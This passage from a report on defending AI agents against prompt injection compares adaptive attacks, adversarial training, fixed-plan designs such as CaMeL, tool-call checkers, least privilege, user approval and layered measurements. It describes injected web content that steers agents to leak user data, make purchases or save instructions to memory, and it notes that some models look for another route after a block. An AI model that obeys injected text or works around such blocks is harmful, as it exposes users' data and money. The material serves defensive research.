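Zhang and colleagues also measured what an attacker gains by adapting, which none of the demonstrations of remote control did. Against the untrained agent, an attacker with up to three injections per task succeeded in 38.8% of cases when it could see the agent's actions and its own previous attempts. When it could see neither, it succeeded in 29.6%, about three-quarters of the full rate. Removing only its view of the agent's actions lowered the rate by two points, to 36.8%. A chain-request server usually sees less than this attacker did, because it receives only what the model sends.

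Neither method appeared to reduce task completion. CoER's agent finished 80.5% of tasks when nobody attacked it, up from 77.9%, and CoDeL's finished 77.9%, up from 63.2%. But the methods take work to prepare, since someone has to build the attackers, generate the demonstrations and probably repeat the work as attacks change. The experiments used small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the CoER tests, the unmodified GLM-5.2 had an attack success rate of 0.4% and completed more tasks than the trained agent. CoER may therefore be mostly a way to bring small models up to the standard of large ones.

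### The power to act

Training still lets the model decide what to do next. An alternative is to fix the sequence of actions before the model reads any outside content. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich that combines such a plan with separate models for instructions and data.

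Suppose that a user asks an assistant to read an article and email a summary to a colleague, Priya. The article is on the attacker's server and contains an opening prompt that tells the model to send the user's city to a second address. CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the article, summarises it and emails the summary to Priya.
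2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the article, including the opening prompt.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the article and produces a summary. It may fall for the opening prompt, but it can only produce text.
4. The software puts that text into the email. No step in the program opens a second address, so the server never receives another request.

In an ordinary tool loop, the server's reply joins the context window and can influence both the next tool the model uses and what it puts in. A fixed plan separates the two. If $u$ is the user's request, $P$ the planning model, $a_k$ the $k$-th action, $x_k$ the input to that action and $s_k$ its result, then

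$$(a_1, \dots, a_n) = P(u), \qquad x_k = f_k(u, s_1, \dots, s_{k-1})$$

The results, which include anything the attacker's server returns, appear only in the second equation. A reply can change a value but cannot add an action. (A program may contain branches, in which case a reply can affect which one runs, but the planning model wrote every branch beforehand.)

Changed values can still do harm. Priya may receive a false summary or a dangerous link, and if her own assistant reads the email, the opening prompt could work there too. If the user also asks for the findings of a second page that the article links to, the plan includes a second fetch, and the attacker chooses its address. CaMeL deals with this by recording where each value came from and checking a set of rules before every tool call. One rule could forbid putting anything from the user's mailbox into a request to an address that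 a stranger supplied.

CaMeL also assumes that the request came from the user. In Reprompt, the planning model would have received the attacker's prompt as $u$, so the attacker would have decided the plan. A fixed plan must therefore be combined with the stricter treatment of links.

On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. But CaMeL offers a guarantee that training can't, as long as its rules are right. The gap in completed tasks could be larger for open-ended work. If a user asks an assistant to deal with whatever the landlord wants in a new email, the assistant can't plan its actions before reading the email. Brodt and colleagues add that researchers have already bypassed fixed plans in some systems.

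Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVisor*, tried a less restrictive approach. The agent chooses its actions as usual, but a second model must approve each tool call. This checker never sees the raw text from outside. It sees the developer's instructions, the user's request and a short structured history, and asks three questions:

- Does the tool suit the assistant's role?
- Does the goal follow from the user's request?
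- Do the details, such as the recipient of an email, match what the user specified?

If a call fails, the checker explains why and the agent tries once more. On average, attacks succeeded 0.65% of the time, and the agents completed 1.45% fewer tasks than without a defence.

The tests used handwritten attacks that did not adapt. The indirect injection attacks were also mostly weak, since six of the seven styles succeeded less than 4% of the time even without a defence. The design has a more serious gap against a server that adapts, because the agent's second attempt runs without another check. Ying and colleagues accept this because one correction was nearly always enough in their tests.

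Least privilege, the security rule that a program should have only the access its task needs, limits the damage when other defences fail. Varonis recommends designing assistants as possible insider threats, with minimal access, audits and checks for unusual behaviour. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker, so separate software caps each refund. Such a cap works just as well after a server has spent ten turns steering the model.

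The simplest way to apply least privilege against data theft is to keep browsing separate from private data, which removes one of Willison's three conditions. Anthropic's documentation recommends using the fetch tool only in trusted environments or with non-sensitive data. This separation makes an assistant much less useful if its main attraction is reading a user's email and looking things up online in the same conversation.

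### Later turns and later sessions

Some safeguards fail because they apply only once. Varonis therefore recommends that checks continue through repeated actions, follow-up requests and regenerated answers. Suppose that a filter removes private data from half of the requests it examines. If it examines only the first of five, the other four get through. If it examines all five and each result is independent, the chance that every request gets through intact is

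$$0.5^5 \approx 0.03$$

The real figure could be much higher, because a filter that misses one kind of data will probably miss it every time. Checking every request adds delay, and Varonis suspects that Microsoft checked only the first one for that reason.

A cap on the number of requests has a smaller drawback. Anthropic lets developers set one for the fetch tool, and a server can't receive more answers than the cap allows. But a cap low enough to stop Reprompt before the question about private conversations would also stop a user from comparing ten products. A cap also does little against an agent on a timer, because the count resets with each run. AgentForger's agent checked for orders every five minutes, so even a cap of one request per run would allow the attacker 288 requests a day.

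Asking the user is a more selective control. Unit 42 considers human approval of sensitive actions the most effective defence against session smuggling, as long as the model can't influence the question. The software should pause the agent and ask through a fixed part of the screen or a separate notification. If the model wrote the question, a hijacked model could describe a share purchase as routine paperwork. OpenAI's version, called Safe Url, checks whether information from the conversation is about to go to a third party. If so, it either shows the user that information and asks for approval, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way.

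Requiring the user's approval would probably have stopped the unwanted share purchase in Unit 42's second test. The clarifying questions in the first test are harder to deal with. If the software asks the user to approve every answer, the user will soon approve without reading, but if it asks only about payments and deletions, the history leaks without the user's approval.

Unit 42 also recommends that the client agent end a conversation that strays from the user's request, and that users be able to see tool calls and outside instructions as they happen. Its remaining recommendation is signed agent identities, which prevent impersonation and leave a reliable record. Unit 42 acknowledges that signatures don't prevent an attacker from taking over a trusted agent. They also wouldn't have helped in Unit 42's own tests if the research assistant had a valid signature.

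Saving to memory should require its own approval step. If ChatGPT had shown the user ZombAI's exact instruction before saving it, the user could have refused. Brodt and colleagues recommend such approval for anything an assistant writes to long-term storage, though they note that people make mistakes. Regularly wiping the memory would also end the attacker's control, but the user would lose the benefit of memory.

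### Costs in the kill-chain paper

Brodt and colleagues rate 21 kinds of countermeasure. These are their ratings for the ones most relevant here:

| Measure | Stage it mainly addresses | Effect on usability | Effort to install | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on incoming text | Initial access | Low | Low | High |
| Fixed plans | Initial access | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Separate models for instructions and data | Initial access | High | High | Medium |
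| Training against attacks | Privilege escalation | Low | High | High |
| User approval | Persistence | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Wiping memory | Persistence | High | High | Low |
| Least privilege at each step | Lateral movement | Medium | High | Medium |

The paper concludes that every measure strong enough to count as prevention significantly affects usability. It also finds that researchers have paid much less attention to the later stages of an attack. It lists only three of the 21 measures as defenses against command and control.

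Those three include filters but not fixed plans, which seems backwards for a chain-request. OpenAI has found that filters usually miss well-developed attacks. A fixed plan lets the server's text in, so it doesn't prevent initial access as the paper defines it. But it stops the reply from adding actions, which command and control depends on. The ratings are therefore a better guide to cost than to which measure breaks the chain.

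### Where do attacks stop?

An attack success rate doesn't reveal whether a failed attack met a suspicious model or a locked door. Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, separated the two by recording everything that passed between an agent's software and its model. The experiment combined three agent programs (Hermes, OpenClaw and Claude Code) with five Chinese models. An attacking agent with permission to send tasks tried three scripts, 20 times each, on all 15 combinations:

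| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused, or did only the harmless part | 451 | 50.1% |
| The model started and then stopped | 124 | 13.8% |
| The model complied, but the agent's software blocked the action | 82 | 9.1% |
| The attack succeeded | 243 | 27.0% |

The models stopped most of the attacks that failed. In the 325 runs where a model fully complied, the software blocked the attack only about a quarter of the time. It did better in some combinations; with one script, OpenClaw blocked every attack even though its model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, had complied every time. Elsewhere, the model often looked for another way to do the same thing after a block, so a block has to cover every route to a harmful result.

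The choice of agent program also made a large difference. Attacks succeeded in 12% of runs on Hermes, 24% on OpenClaw and 45% on Claude Code, which here ran on the Chinese models and not on Claude. Han traced much of Hermes's advantage to a short warning that it adds to messages from other agents. The warning tells the model to treat the message as untrusted and not to follow instructions inside it. Han then tested similar warnings on three channels, with 20 runs per condition:

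| Channel in Hermes | Success without the warning | Success with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Message from another agent | 60% | 0% |
| Description of a connected tool | 95% | 0% |
| Memory of an earlier successful attack | 35% | 0% |

A few words of text add almost no overhead, so these results look remarkable. Han used labels on messages and tools to warn the model in plain language what to be careful about, while Ye and colleagues varied technical markers. This difference may explain why Han's results seem to conflict with Ye and colleagues' finding that models pay little attention to the label around a text, since a model could follow a written warning and still overlook a marker.

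Han deliberately chose the script and model for which the difference between agent programs was greatest, so the average benefit is probably smaller. With only 20 runs, a true success rate of 10% would still produce no successes about 12% of the time. The attack scripts were also fixed, so they could not adapt to the warning.

The attack aimed to get the agent to install a program that would then take orders directly from the attacker, so it was not a full chain-request. The model had to be tricked into installing the program but played no part in what followed. In a chain-request, the model must also follow every later instruction, so a warning or a refusal has more chances to stop the attack.

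### Should training or architecture carry the weight?

The case for training rests on its results and convenience. OpenAI reports that refusals stop most of the data-theft attempts it knows of, and recent Claude models withstood every attempt in the Trajectory Labs test. The agents in the CoDeL and CoER experiments became both safer and more useful, whereas agents using CaMeL can no longer complete some tasks. Training also works for open-ended requests that no one can plan in advance, and developers can keep improving it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that looks for weaknesses in its browser agent so that the company can fix them before criminals find them. OpenAI expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a person.

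Supporters of architectural limits reply that a low success rate only describes the attacks someone has tried. The CoDeL experiments support their view, since just delaying the harmful step more than tripled the success rate against a model trained to resist injection. CoER's rise from 0.2% to 14.1% on an outside test also supports it. David C's argument that a language model is inherently confusable leads to the same conclusion, as does Pant and colleagues' proof that training can't guarantee that a model will separate instructions from data.

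A company that rents a model from a provider usually can't retrain it against new attacks. Han points out that such a company controls only the surrounding software, including the labels, permissions and blocks.

The two camps partly agree. OpenAI says that defence cannot rely only on filtering inputs, and recommends systems that limit the damage when manipulation succeeds. A planned system also benefits from a well-trained model, because a reply can still corrupt a summary or an address. The camps disagree mainly over how much usefulness to give up for a guarantee, which depends on what the agent can reach. An assistant that looks up recipes can rely on training, and architectural limits that lowered its task completion rate by seven percentage points would add little security. If an agent can read a company's mailbox and open web pages, even a small failure rate across thousands of users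 means real thefts. Such an agent should rely mainly on architectural limits, at least for sending data out, spending money and writing to memory.
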